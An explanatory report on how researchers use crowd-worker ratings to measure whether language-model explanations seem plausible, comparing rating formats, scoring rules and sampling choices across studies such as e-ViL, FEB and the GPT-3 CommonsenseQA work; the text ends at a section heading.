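# Measuring whether model-generated explanations are plausible to human raters

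## What plausibility ratings of explanations are

A plausibility rating is a person's judgement of how convincingly an explanation justifies an answer. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) collect these ratings for the reasons that language models give with their answers. The raters are usually crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) reports one such study. In one item, raters compared explanations for the answer to a question from CommonsenseQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The question was what results from applying for a job, and there were five choices: anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep, and being employed. The dataset lists "being employed" as correct. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is now obsolete,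 gave the explanation "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." Most of that sentence restates the question and the answer. All three raters still preferred it to the explanation in CoS-E, a dataset of reasons written by crowd workers, which read "being employed applying for job". Two of the three also preferred it to the explanation in a later dataset, ECQA, although that one mentions the interview that comes between applying and being hired.

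A rater could see that GPT-3's sentence is grammatical, roughly true, and on topic. The rater could also notice that the sentence doesn't explain why applying leads to employment, and may or may not lower the rating for that.

The raters also could not judge whether the explanation favours "being employed" over "anxiety and fear", because Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the four wrong choices and told raters to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. The ECQA entry ends by dismissing "the other options", which the raters could not see, and the researchers concede that their design may have counted slightly against that dataset. The raters could not learn how GPT-3 reached an answer either, because the researchers had put the correct answer in the prompt and asked only for the reason. When they let GPT-3 answer for itself, it got 50.8% of their CommonsenseQA questions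 right, against 20% for guessing.

### Explanations, plausibility and faithfulness

GPT-3's sentence is a free-text explanation, which is written in ordinary sentences and may include facts from outside the input. A highlight explanation consists of words selected from the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review whose writer "thought the acting was terrible". The model labels the review negative and gives "the acting was terrible" as the explanation.

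Highlights cannot show a reason that is not in the text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human-written or human-marked explanations, gives the example of a white race dog that runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in another. The sentences contradict each other because race tracks are not usually in people's yards, which neither sentence says. Nor can anyone highlight the absence of an insult in a harmless comment. The review also lists structured explanations, such as chains of facts, which limit what the writer can say. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, adds chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Many papers use the word "rationale" for several of these forms at once.

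The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. The terms were not settled when the paper was written, and partly still aren't. "Persuasiveness" often means plausibility, while "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and sometimes "explainability" mean faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers conflated the two properties or never said which one they were testing. Ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who could check an explanation against the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation.

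Definitions of plausibility vary. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing towards the model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) describe plausibility as subjective satisfaction with how an explanation justifies an answer, which makes it depend on the reader as much as on the text. Sun's thesis describes plausible explanations as those that appear understandable, coherent and convincing. It distinguishes plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do something, such as decide when to accept a model's verdict.

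The same explanation can be rated differently under these wordings. "Being employed applying for job" is barely coherent. GPT-3's sentence is coherent, but a strict reader could say that it justifies nothing. A single plausibility score does not show which of the two standards a rater used.

### Three measurements under one name

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to show someone the question, the answer and the explanation, and ask how well the explanation justifies the answer, or which of two explanations justifies it better. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters to compare two explanations for the job question.

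A cheaper way to measure the plausibility of highlights needs no new raters. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets of highlights, compares the words that a model selects with words that people marked earlier. One of its measures is intersection over union, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. A value above 0.5 counts as a match.

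Suppose a person marks "the acting was terrible" in the film review and the model selects "thought the acting was terrible". The selections share four words out of five, an overlap of 0.8, which counts as a match. If the model selects only "terrible", the overlap is one word out of four, or 0.25, which does not. Yet a rater shown "terrible" as the reason for a negative label might find it entirely convincing. Overlap can also be zero when the two reasons are the same. If a review contains "great" twice, the person may mark one occurrence and the model the other.

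People do not highlight exactly the same words as each other. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with reference markings using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the annotator's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference words that the annotator selected. Average F1 ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87 on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. They treat both overlap with human highlights and subjective ratings as evidence of plausibility, but point out that neither shows whether the model relied on the words in the explanation.

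In research on common sense, "plausibility" often describes the answer rather than the explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely. For example, people rated "bedroom" as a place where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Some raters also saw an argument for or against the answer, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to test whether it would change their rating. People judged the arguments themselves only in a small pilot, held to choose the model that would write them, in which four annotators picked the argument that explained best and was most believable. Readers searching the literature quickly can easily miss that every "plausibility rating" in the main study is of an answer, even where a model-written "rationale"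 appears beside it.

From here on, a plausibility rating means a person's direct judgement of an explanation. This report discusses overlap scores and ratings of answers only for comparison.

### How crowd work operates

Most of the early studies ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The person or organisation posting the work, called the requester, divides it into Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), web pages that workers complete and submit for a fixed payment. A HIT may contain one or more explanations. Requesters release HITs in batches, usually one for each model and dataset, and approve or reject each submission. A worker's approval rate is the share of past HITs that requesters accepted, which gives other requesters a rough guide to the worker's reliability. Wiegreffe and colleagues admitted only workers with a rate above 98% and more than 5,000 approved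 HITs.

Because payment goes by the task, the hourly wage depends on the requester's estimate of how long a HIT takes. Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed at $15 an hour and checked median working times every few batches:

| Type of HIT | Payment | Median time in the first round | Implied hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two explanations | $0.12 | about 30 seconds | about $14 |
| Rate one explanation on several qualities | $0.25 | about 1 minute | about $15 |
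| Accept or reject five explanations | $0.20 | 35 to 39 seconds | about $18 to $21 |

Each comparison covered 250 explanations with three raters each, for a total of 750 HITs and $90 in wages at 12 cents per HIT. Sixteen people did all of the work in the comparison of GPT-3 with CoS-E. Other designs and platforms can cost more. Palta and colleagues also paid $15 an hour, but recruited through Prolific, and put the cost of their main study, which collected 3,000 new human ratings, at $1,000. They thought that expensive enough to justify running the pilot first.

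### From writing explanations to rating them

Crowd workers' first role in this field was to write explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) used Mechanical Turk to add explanations to a large set of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote a reason using at least half of them. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), CoS-E (2019) asked workers "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" and also had them highlight words before writing. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that such collections are used to give models extra training signal on the task itself, to train models to explain their own predictions, and to provide reference explanations for scoring a model's output.

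Camburu and colleagues tried scoring their model's explanations against references with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the runs of words a text shares with a reference. The model scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 that explanations by different people for the same sentence pair scored against each other. The researchers then read the model's explanations for the first 100 test items themselves. Among the 80 items where the model had chosen the right label, 34.68% of the explanations were correct, with partial credit for incomplete ones. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this purpose and relied on human evaluation instead.

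Good explanations of the same answer can differ in meaning as well as wording. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer yes. One good reason is that she is smiling broadly, and another is that her team has just scored. Even a measure that handled paraphrase perfectly would mark one of them down if the dataset contained only the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović make the same objection to datasets with one explanation per item and recommend collecting several.

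Some reference explanations were also bad. In CoS-E, the question of what little Sarah thought boys had, with the answer "cooties", has the explanation "american horror comedy film directed". The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is attached in error to 529 different items, probably by one person. When Narang and colleagues wrote their own careful explanations for CoS-E questions and scored them against the dataset's, the BLEU score was 0.51 out of 100. Their model, which was trained on the dataset and had learned its patterns, scored 5.17.

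Narang and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each explanation supported the label. They argued that human judgement was the most reliable test, and that they needed a crowd because their experiments were so many and so large. Five raters judged each of 100 items per dataset, and an explanation counted as good if most of the five said it supported the label. By that count, 30% of the CoS-E explanations generated by their model, a version of Google's T5, were good, compared with 16% of the dataset's own. On e-SNLI, the figures were 90% and 78%. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparison still matters because it showed that raters can prefer a model's explanation to the reference, which means agreement with the reference can't define quality.

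Researchers then began using ratings to rank models. Marasović and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-3's explanations averaged at most 51% plausibility over four datasets, while human-written ones averaged 76%, though both figures are now dated. Kayser and colleagues also had the reference explanations rated, to check the data. Twelve people judged each of 300 examples from each of three datasets, and the share they found at least weakly justifying ranged from 82.8% to 91.4%.

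Wiegreffe and colleagues instead used ratings as training data. They had GPT-3 write five explanations per question, asked workers to accept or reject each one, and trained a second model on those judgments to pick the explanation that people would accept. Without this filter, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation in 45.7% of comparisons and ECQA's in 44.5%, with the rest ties. With the filter, GPT-3's share rose to 70.1%. This method has workers judge explanations rather than write them, which is quicker and cheaper.

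In work from 2025 and 2026, the rating often plays a smaller role. Sun notes that human evaluation takes so much time and money that researchers commonly run it on a small subset of explanations as a quality check. Two of the methods in Sun's thesis aim to make free-text explanations more faithful, and human raters verify that the methods have not made the explanations worse to read.

Plausibility scores from different studies are seldom comparable. Kayser and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of explanations for images differed in their datasets, the question raters answered, whether raters scored one explanation or ranked several, and the formula for calculating a final score from the responses.

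## The questions raters are asked and how answers become scores

Researchers who want a plausibility score must choose a question, the answers raters may give, and a rule for turning those answers into a number. Each choice can change which explanation scores highest. The job question from CommonsenseQA is a useful test case because its three explanations have different faults: GPT-3's sentence is repetitive, the CoS-E fragment is barely readable, and the ECQA entry discusses the hidden options. The only published votes on this item come from head-to-head comparisons, so its ratings in other formats below are made up.

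### Yes, weak yes, weak no, no

The main question for raters in the *e-ViL* study was whether the explanation justified the answer. They could choose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which the researchers scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people rated each model-written explanation, and its score was the average of their ratings.

Suppose three people read GPT-3's sentence about the job. One finds it true and on topic and answers yes. Another notices the repetition and answers weak yes. The third thinks that restating an answer doesn't justify it, and answers no. The score is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

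Two answers of weak yes and one of weak no also average 5/9, so a published average of 0.56 could come from either set of answers. The raters in this second set all find the sentence middling, whereas the first three disagree about what counts as a justification.

The scoring rule also assumes equal steps, so moving from no to weak no adds as much as moving from weak no to weak yes. Many people would put the biggest gap in the middle, where the verdict changes from no to yes. *e-ViL*'s ratings of human-written explanations show how much can depend on this assumption. VQA-X asks questions about photographs, VCR asks questions about film scenes, and e-SNLI-VE asks whether a sentence is true of a photograph. The last column applies the equal-step rule to the published percentages.

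| Dataset | No | Weak no | Weak yes | Yes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 4.1% | 4.5% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 0.85 |
| VCR | 6.9% | 5.2% | 36.6% | 51.3% | 0.77 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 10.3% | 6.9% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 0.76 |

VQA-X ranks first under any scoring rule that keeps the four answers in order, but the order of VCR and e-SNLI-VE depends on the rule. VCR is slightly ahead if the four answers are scored in equal steps and five points ahead if either kind of yes counts as approval, but e-SNLI-VE leads by almost four points if only a plain yes counts. Publishing the percentage for each answer, as in this table, lets readers check whether a ranking holds under a different rule.

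*e-ViL* shows raters only explanations of answers that the model got right, then multiplies the average rating by the model's accuracy to get an overall score. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and averages 0.8 for its explanations gets 0.48, as does a model with 80% accuracy and an average of 0.6. Multiplying by accuracy gives every explanation of a wrong answer a score of zero, which the researchers describe as a simplification. It also departs from the definition of plausibility under which an explanation can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

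The raters also ticked shortcomings from a list, because a single verdict doesn't show what a rater disliked. An explanation might not justify the answer well enough, as when "because it's cloudy" is given as the reason the sea is rough. It might describe the image wrongly, for example by mentioning a person on a surfboard when the picture shows a dog. Or it might be nonsense, such as "a man cannot be a man".

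*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) kept the four answers and their weights but used a longer list. One added option is that the explanation is too trivial because it only repeats one of the sentences. That option would fit GPT-3's sentence about the job. Without it, a rater who notices the repetition can record it only by lowering the verdict, and some raters won't. An explanation can therefore score well on this question by being true, readable and clearly connected to the answer, even if it tells the reader nothing new.

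### Asking how much an explanation adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, collected human ratings in two stages to check an automatic metric. Raters first said whether the explanation justified the answer. If they said no, the explanation scored −1. If they said yes, they then judged whether it supplied no additional information (0), little (1), some (2) or enough (3).

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked raters almost the same questions, also to check a metric. The second was about information beyond what the question and answer state. The scale again ran from −1 to 3.

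On the job question, a rater might accept that GPT-3's sentence supports "being employed" but score it 0 for adding no relevant information. Its remark that employment is "a positive outcome" is new but irrelevant to why applications lead to jobs. The ECQA entry might score 2 because it mentions the interview. The CoS-E fragment would get 0 from a lenient rater and −1 from a strict one. These scores would put ECQA first, although two of the three real raters preferred GPT-3's sentence to ECQA's in a side-by-side comparison.

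The studies combine their raters' answers differently. Suppose one rater finds that an explanation justifies the answer with plenty of new information (a score of 3), and the other two find that it doesn't justify the answer at all (−1 each). Jiang and colleagues average the three scores, which gives (3 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. Chen and colleagues take a majority vote on the first stage, so the one favorable rating has no effect and the explanation gets −1.

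Raters' training also matters. Chen and colleagues had trained their workers to recognise empty restatements, so they did not ask them to rate the deliberately empty explanations built for testing the metric. The ratings therefore reflect a standard that the researchers taught, which untrained readers may not share. The workers judged explanations for 230 ECQA questions and rated the human-written ones higher than those from three versions of T5.

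Neither stage tests whether an explanation is true. Jiang and colleagues told raters to ignore the possibility that the given answer was wrong. One of their items asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, with "true" as the given answer. GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer was not accurate. That reply doesn't support the given answer, so a rater who follows the instructions has to answer no, which gives the reply the lowest score on the scale, while a confident argument that the wall is long enough could get a 3.

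### A separate rating for each quality

Wiegreffe and colleagues collected ratings on seven attributes. Raters first saw the explanation without the question and said whether it was grammatical. They also said whether it was generally false, partly true, generally true, or impossible to judge without more information. The answer about truth gives two attributes. Generality is whether the rater could judge the statement's truth, and factuality is how true the rater judged it to be.

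The rater then sees the question and answer, and says whether the explanation provides new facts or reasoning, whether these are relevant to justifying the answer, and whether the explanation gives too little, enough or too much information. For CommonsenseQA, each of the last two questions appears only if the rater said yes to the one before. The researchers asked about the seventh attribute, whether the explanation is acceptable overall, in a separate run of the study.

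GPT-3's sentence about the job passes easily when read alone because it is grammatical and generally true. The CoS-E fragment probably fails on grammar, and a rater might not be able to tell what it means. Once the question appears, the rater has to decide whether "a positive outcome" is new information. If so, the rater next marks it as irrelevant and is never asked about amount.

The average ratings for a larger set of 250 CommonsenseQA questions show the same pattern. Scores run from −1 to 1. For the amount of information, 0 is best, a negative score means too little, and a positive score means too much.

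| Attribute | GPT-3 | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Support for the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

ECQA's explanations scored higher than GPT-3's on new information and support for the answer, but clearly lower on acceptability. One likely reason is their poor grammar. Another is that they discuss wrong answer choices that were hidden from raters, so raters often thought the explanations contained too much information. Which set of explanations ranks first therefore depends on whether a study reports acceptability or new information.

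Wiegreffe and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between acceptability and each of the other attributes. This measure compares two rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. Grammar had the highest correlation (0.31), followed by generality (0.25), support for the answer (0.22), factuality (0.17), amount of information (0.16) and new information (0.05).

All of the correlations are weak, and they don't show that raters care about grammar and not about content. They pool individual ratings from five sets of explanations. One set, CoS-E, is both ungrammatical and widely disliked, which could account for part of the 0.31 correlation for grammar. ECQA could lower the correlation for new information, because its explanations provide a lot of it but raters found other faults in them. Raters judged acceptability in a separate run, so the person who judged an explanation's grammar may not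 have been the one who judged whether it was acceptable.

The filter the researchers trained on acceptability votes is evidence against the simple reading. For 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA questions, it picked a different explanation from GPT-3's default one. On those questions, the average score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and support for the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. When the candidates were all fluent sentences by the same model, the filter tended to select more informative explanations.

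Acceptability is a yes-or-no judgement, so researchers also have to decide how many raters must say yes. Papers that set different thresholds can report very different scores for the same ratings. For GPT-3's default explanations for CommonsenseQA, 46.3% were acceptable when all three raters had to say yes, and 77.9% when only two did. For SNLI, the sentence pairs that e-SNLI explains, the figures were 31.5% and 51.0%.

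Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied which qualities drive people's choices in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They took existing votes between pairs of chatbot responses, kept those on questions that call for reasoning, and scored each response on 12 attributes. They then trained a model to predict the votes from those scores and measured how much each attribute contributed. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The paper defines plausibility more narrowly than most, as whether a text "sounds right" regardless of its truth.

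Grammar is not among the five strongest predictors in any of their analyses. The chatbots in the data, such as GPT-4 and Claude v1, write grammatically nearly all the time, so grammar hardly varies and can't explain why people prefer one response to another. The comparison with 2021 is loose, though, because AI judges gave most of the attribute scores, and the human scores came from three of the researchers, who rated a sample.

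Scoring attributes separately also changed some of the rankings. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic, while Claude v1 did badly on repetition. All three models are now obsolete. Li and colleagues recommend attribute scores because a preference alone hides such differences. However, this method requires more questions per explanation, and someone must decide how to weight the attributes to produce a single ranking.

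### Choosing between two explanations

In their head-to-head comparisons, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters to choose the better explanation or mark the two as equally good or equally bad, ignoring minor grammar and spelling mistakes. The instructions included worked examples. In one, the question is where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, and the answer is a house. The instructions recommend the explanation that people keep such things at home for personal use over the explanation that a house has lanterns, because only the first accounts for "not for sale".

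GPT-3's sentence about the job has the same fault as the lantern sentence that the instructions reject, but raters still preferred it in both of its comparisons. Being readable was enough to beat the CoS-E fragment. The result shows that people liked it better than the alternatives, not whether anyone thought it was good.

The researchers used this format to test how much GPT-3's results depended on its prompt. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 solved examples, each with an explanation for the model to imitate. At first, these explanations came from the datasets, and GPT-3 reproduced their faults, including the misspelled line about rivers and valleys in CoS-E. The researchers then wrote their own explanations for the 115 examples they drew the prompts from. Finally, they added the filter. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of comparisons won by GPT-3's explanation, and the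 second is the percentage won by the human-written one. The rest were ties.

| Human-written explanations | GPT-3 with dataset examples | GPT-3 with the researchers' examples | With the filter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

With the dataset's own examples in the prompt, raters preferred ECQA's human-written explanations to GPT-3's by 18 points. With the researchers' better examples, the same model's explanations did as well as ECQA's. When raters compared the two sets of GPT-3 explanations directly, they preferred those from the researchers' examples by 74.7% to 15.9%. Whether people prefer a model's explanations to human ones therefore depends partly on the prompt. The filtered result against ECQA needs some caution because raters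 agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance.

The same table shows that GPT-3's win rate depends heavily on which dataset it is compared with. With the researchers' examples, GPT-3 won 79% of its comparisons with CoS-E and 46% of those with ECQA, so neither figure alone measures GPT-3's quality. Ties are also hard to interpret, because the published share combines "equally good" with "equally bad". More than a third of the first comparisons with CoS-E were ties, and given that dataset's poor quality, many of those may have been pairs of bad explanations.

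Head-to-head votes and ratings of single explanations can also give different results. GPT-3 and ECQA were level in direct comparison, but GPT-3 had much higher average acceptability (0.5 versus 0.1). For e-SNLI, human-written explanations won the direct comparison by only nine points, but their acceptability averaged 0.7, versus 0.0 for GPT-3. Raters who compare two texts can reward a small advantage in either, while raters who see only one have to judge it by their own standard, so a fault that both texts share may count more against each.

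### Guessing the model's answer

Another format hides the model's answer and asks raters to guess it. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) used this format in *UNIREX* to compare methods of selecting highlight explanations. Five raters read 50 short film reviews with certain words highlighted, guessed whether the model had labelled each review positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a second study, raters saw the model's label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it.

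| Source of highlights | Correct guesses | Confidence | Fit with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| People | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX (DLM-FP) | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX (AA-FP) | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

Raters guessed most accurately from the best UNIREX method's highlights but gave the human highlights the highest ratings. The 2.4-point gap in guessing accuracy is too small to mean much, because five raters judging fifty reviews make 250 guesses per method, and 2.4 percentage points is only six of them. Agreement between raters was also low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.2456 for the guesses, 0.1282 for confidence and 0.1561 for fit. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult plausibility is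 to measure.

A2R+P had learned to select words that people would select, and its highlights overlapped well with human ones. But the underlying model often got the review's label wrong. Raters saw sensible-looking highlights, inferred the sensible label, and correctly guessed the model's label only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were also more confident than with any other automatic method. Neither the overlap scores nor the raters' confidence would have revealed the problem.

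People guessed most accurately with no highlights; reading the whole review was usually enough. Human highlights lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Those two rows are directly comparable because in both, a guess was correct if it matched the dataset's label. For the automatic methods, a guess was correct if it matched the model's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. Without the unmarked reviews as a baseline, 83.6% would look like evidence that highlights help.

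This format works badly for free-text explanations that name the answer. If raters had to guess which of the five choices GPT-3 was explaining in the job question, the words "being employed" in its sentence would give the answer away. The CoS-E fragment would give it away too. Both would get a perfect score, the same as the ECQA entry, whereas the two-stage question would separate all three.

### Whether good systems still get different scores

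A rating scale stops being useful for comparing models when nearly every explanation scores near the top. Of the ratings described so far, those in Jiang and colleagues' 2024 study show this most clearly. Four models explained the answers to 229 yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. On the scale from −1 to 3, GPT-4 averaged 2.69, GPT-3.5 2.32, Llama 2 7B 1.16, and Flan-T5 Large, a small Google model, 0.39.

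The scale separated these four well, but it left little room for a better model to score higher than GPT-4. GPT-4's average of 2.69 means that at least 69% of its ratings were the maximum and fewer than 8% were a no at the first stage. If the researchers had asked only whether the explanation justified the answer, GPT-4 would have scored at least 92% and GPT-3.5 at least 83%.

Scores for some attributes reached the maximum earlier. GPT-3's average grammar score was already 1.0 out of 1 in 2021. Wiegreffe and colleagues also counted the questions for which two of the three raters accepted at least one of GPT-3's five candidate explanations. This was true of 97.7% of CommonsenseQA questions. Requiring all three raters to accept the explanation lowered the figure to 79.5%, which left more room to measure improvement.

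More recent work doesn't settle whether the four-answer scale has the same problem. Yang and colleagues collected ratings from 468 people for 1,560 explanations, on tasks such as checking claims against evidence. Their 13 models had average scores between 0.408 and 0.679 out of 1, well below the maximum. But these were versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B, small models that the researchers had trained further on explanation datasets, partly because running larger models that extensively would have cost too much. Twelve of the 13 scored between 0.589 and 0.679, so the scale separated one bad model from the rest but did little to rank the others.

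In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of film recommendations written by a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b. They varied the prompt to produce 18 types of explanation and had 216 people rate a selection. They used six statements rather than asking whether an explanation justified the recommendation. The statements covered matters such as satisfaction, understanding why the film appeared, and wanting to watch it. One was that the explanation would help the reader notice when recommendations are wrong, on which a fluent explanation could score low even if it got full marks for satisfaction.

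The same study found that people did not reliably detect false content in the explanations. High scores are therefore harder to interpret, because a false explanation can be rated as highly as a true one. The researchers recommend checking factual accuracy separately and piloting the rating questions before the main study.

It is not yet known whether the strongest models of 2026 would bunch together at the top of the four-answer or two-stage scales. Most of the older results come from short commonsense questions that are easy for such models, so bunching is likely there, and harder questions might spread the scores out again. Head-to-head comparison has no such maximum score, although raters may mostly declare ties between two excellent explanations. Rating human-written explanations alongside the models' gives a more realistic upper limit than the end of the scale. In *e-ViL*, the human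 explanations averaged between 0.76 and 0.85, so a model that scored 0.85 on those questions would have matched the highest human average.

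## Choosing the explanations and arranging them in batches

A plausibility score also depends on which explanations the researchers pick and what else a rater sees in the same sitting. Two protocols from 2021, *e-ViL* and the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB), describe these choices in enough detail to trace them from test set to published score. For FEB, Marasović and colleagues adapted the *e-ViL* procedure to text-only tasks.

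### From test set to score in e-ViL

*e-ViL* compared four models on three datasets. It shuffled each test set once and, for each model, kept the first 300 questions in the shuffled order that the model had answered correctly. The order was the same for every model, so the samples overlap about as much as the models' correct answers allow. *e-ViL* decided against using only questions that all four models got right, because the weakest model would then have determined the sample and a future model might fail some of those questions.

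A HIT contained ten questions. For each one, the rater looked at the image and chose an answer from three options. The rater then read two unlabelled explanations of the correct answer, one written by the model and one taken from the dataset, rated each on the four-point scale, and ticked its shortcomings. Three people answered each question, so one model on one dataset needed 300 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 ratings, and the whole study needed 21,600. The researchers ended up with 19,194.

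Making raters answer the question first forces them to look at the image and think before they judge. It also exposes people who click at random, because the researchers know the right answers. A rater with too many wrong answers could not submit the HIT, and the researchers discarded a rater's judgements on any question that the rater got wrong. For 34 of the 3,600 model-written explanations, all three raters got the question wrong, which left no ratings. As a result of this safeguard, every rating that counts comes from someone who has just chosen the answer that the explanation supports, and who may be easier to convince than someone who doubts that answer.

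The researchers rated one model's explanations at a time because of anchoring. A middling explanation can look good after several bad ones and poor after several excellent ones. If the same person rated explanations from all four models together, each model's score would depend partly on the other three.

The reference explanation gives raters in every batch a similar standard of comparison. The researchers left it unlabelled so that raters would not favour it because a human wrote it, and they did not ask raters to compare the two explanations. They also suggested in the instructions that raters think of their own explanation before reading either one, and judge both against it.

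### Six explanations from each of sixty splits

FEB tests models that have seen only 48 solved examples of a task, so the results depend heavily on which 48 the model gets. Marasović and colleagues therefore drew 60 random splits of each dataset into training and test examples, and ran each model on all of them. To keep the human ratings from depending on a single split, they took the first six correctly answered questions from each one, or 360 in total.

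For tasks with fixed labels, they also balanced the six items across labels. On e-SNLI, they planned to take two sentence pairs for each of the three labels. On SBIC, a set of social media posts, they planned to take three offensive posts and three harmless ones. Raters again worked through ten items per HIT, one model at a time, with a reference explanation beside each generated one. Three raters judged each item.

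For one dataset, ECQA, the researchers had to drop the safeguard of having raters answer the question first, because they could not teach raters to pick the most likely answer when several were likely. In the job question, for example, the dataset's answer is "being employed", but plenty of people who have applied for jobs would choose "anxiety and fear". Keeping the step would have excluded many raters who understood the question but disagreed with the dataset.

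Dropping the step also left the researchers with no check that ECQA raters had read the question or accepted the answer. Raters agreed less on ECQA than on the other three datasets. The missing step may have contributed to this, as may the ambiguity that led the researchers to remove it.

The table gives the average plausibility scores out of 100. The ComVE task is to choose which of two sentences makes less sense. The two T5-type models have 200 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and all the models are now obsolete.

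| Explanations from | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC, all posts | SBIC, offensive | SBIC, not offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small T5-type model | 16.7 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 58.0 | 21.4 | 94.6 |
| Large T5-type model | 41.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 33.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 42.2 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 92.7 |
| People | 77.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 94.7 |

### How pooling hides failure

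Half of the SBIC sample consists of harmless posts, for which the reference explanation is always "This post does not imply anything offensive." The models learned to produce this sentence, and raters accepted it almost every time. Even the small T5-type model scored 94.6 on harmless posts. This helps explain why SBIC looks like the easiest of the four tasks. GPT-3's score of 72.7 is only seven points below that of the human explanations, compared with a gap of 26 points or more on the other datasets.

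An explanation of an offensive post has to specify which group the post targets and what it implies about that group, or identify the post as a personal attack. On these posts, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and the small model 21.4. The gap is 31 points on offensive posts but less than 15 in the pooled score, because the stock sentence raises both models' pooled scores. For this reason, Marasović and colleagues treat the score on offensive posts as the main result. Using it instead of the pooled score lowers GPT-3's average over the four datasets from 50.6 to 45.6.

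Pooling can also make different models look alike. On e-SNLI, GPT-3 and the large T5-type model are less than a point apart overall. But GPT-3 was much better at explaining why one sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the other (66.0 to 46.8), while the T5-type model was better at explaining contradictions (50.9 to 43.8). Both scored 27.1 when the second sentence follows from the first. People also got their lowest score on that label, 63.5, since it is hard to explain why something obvious is true without repeating it.

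GPT-3's average e-SNLI score would be 45.6 with equal numbers of each label, but the published average is 42.4. The lower figure would fit a sample with about 70 "neither" pairs instead of the planned 120. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-3 on only 18 questions per split, compared with 350 for the other models, so there may often have been too few correctly answered "neither" pairs to fill the sample. If so, the sampling partly explains GPT-3's near-tie with the T5-type model. Publishing the number of items for each label alongside the scores would settle such questions.

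### Choosing only correct answers

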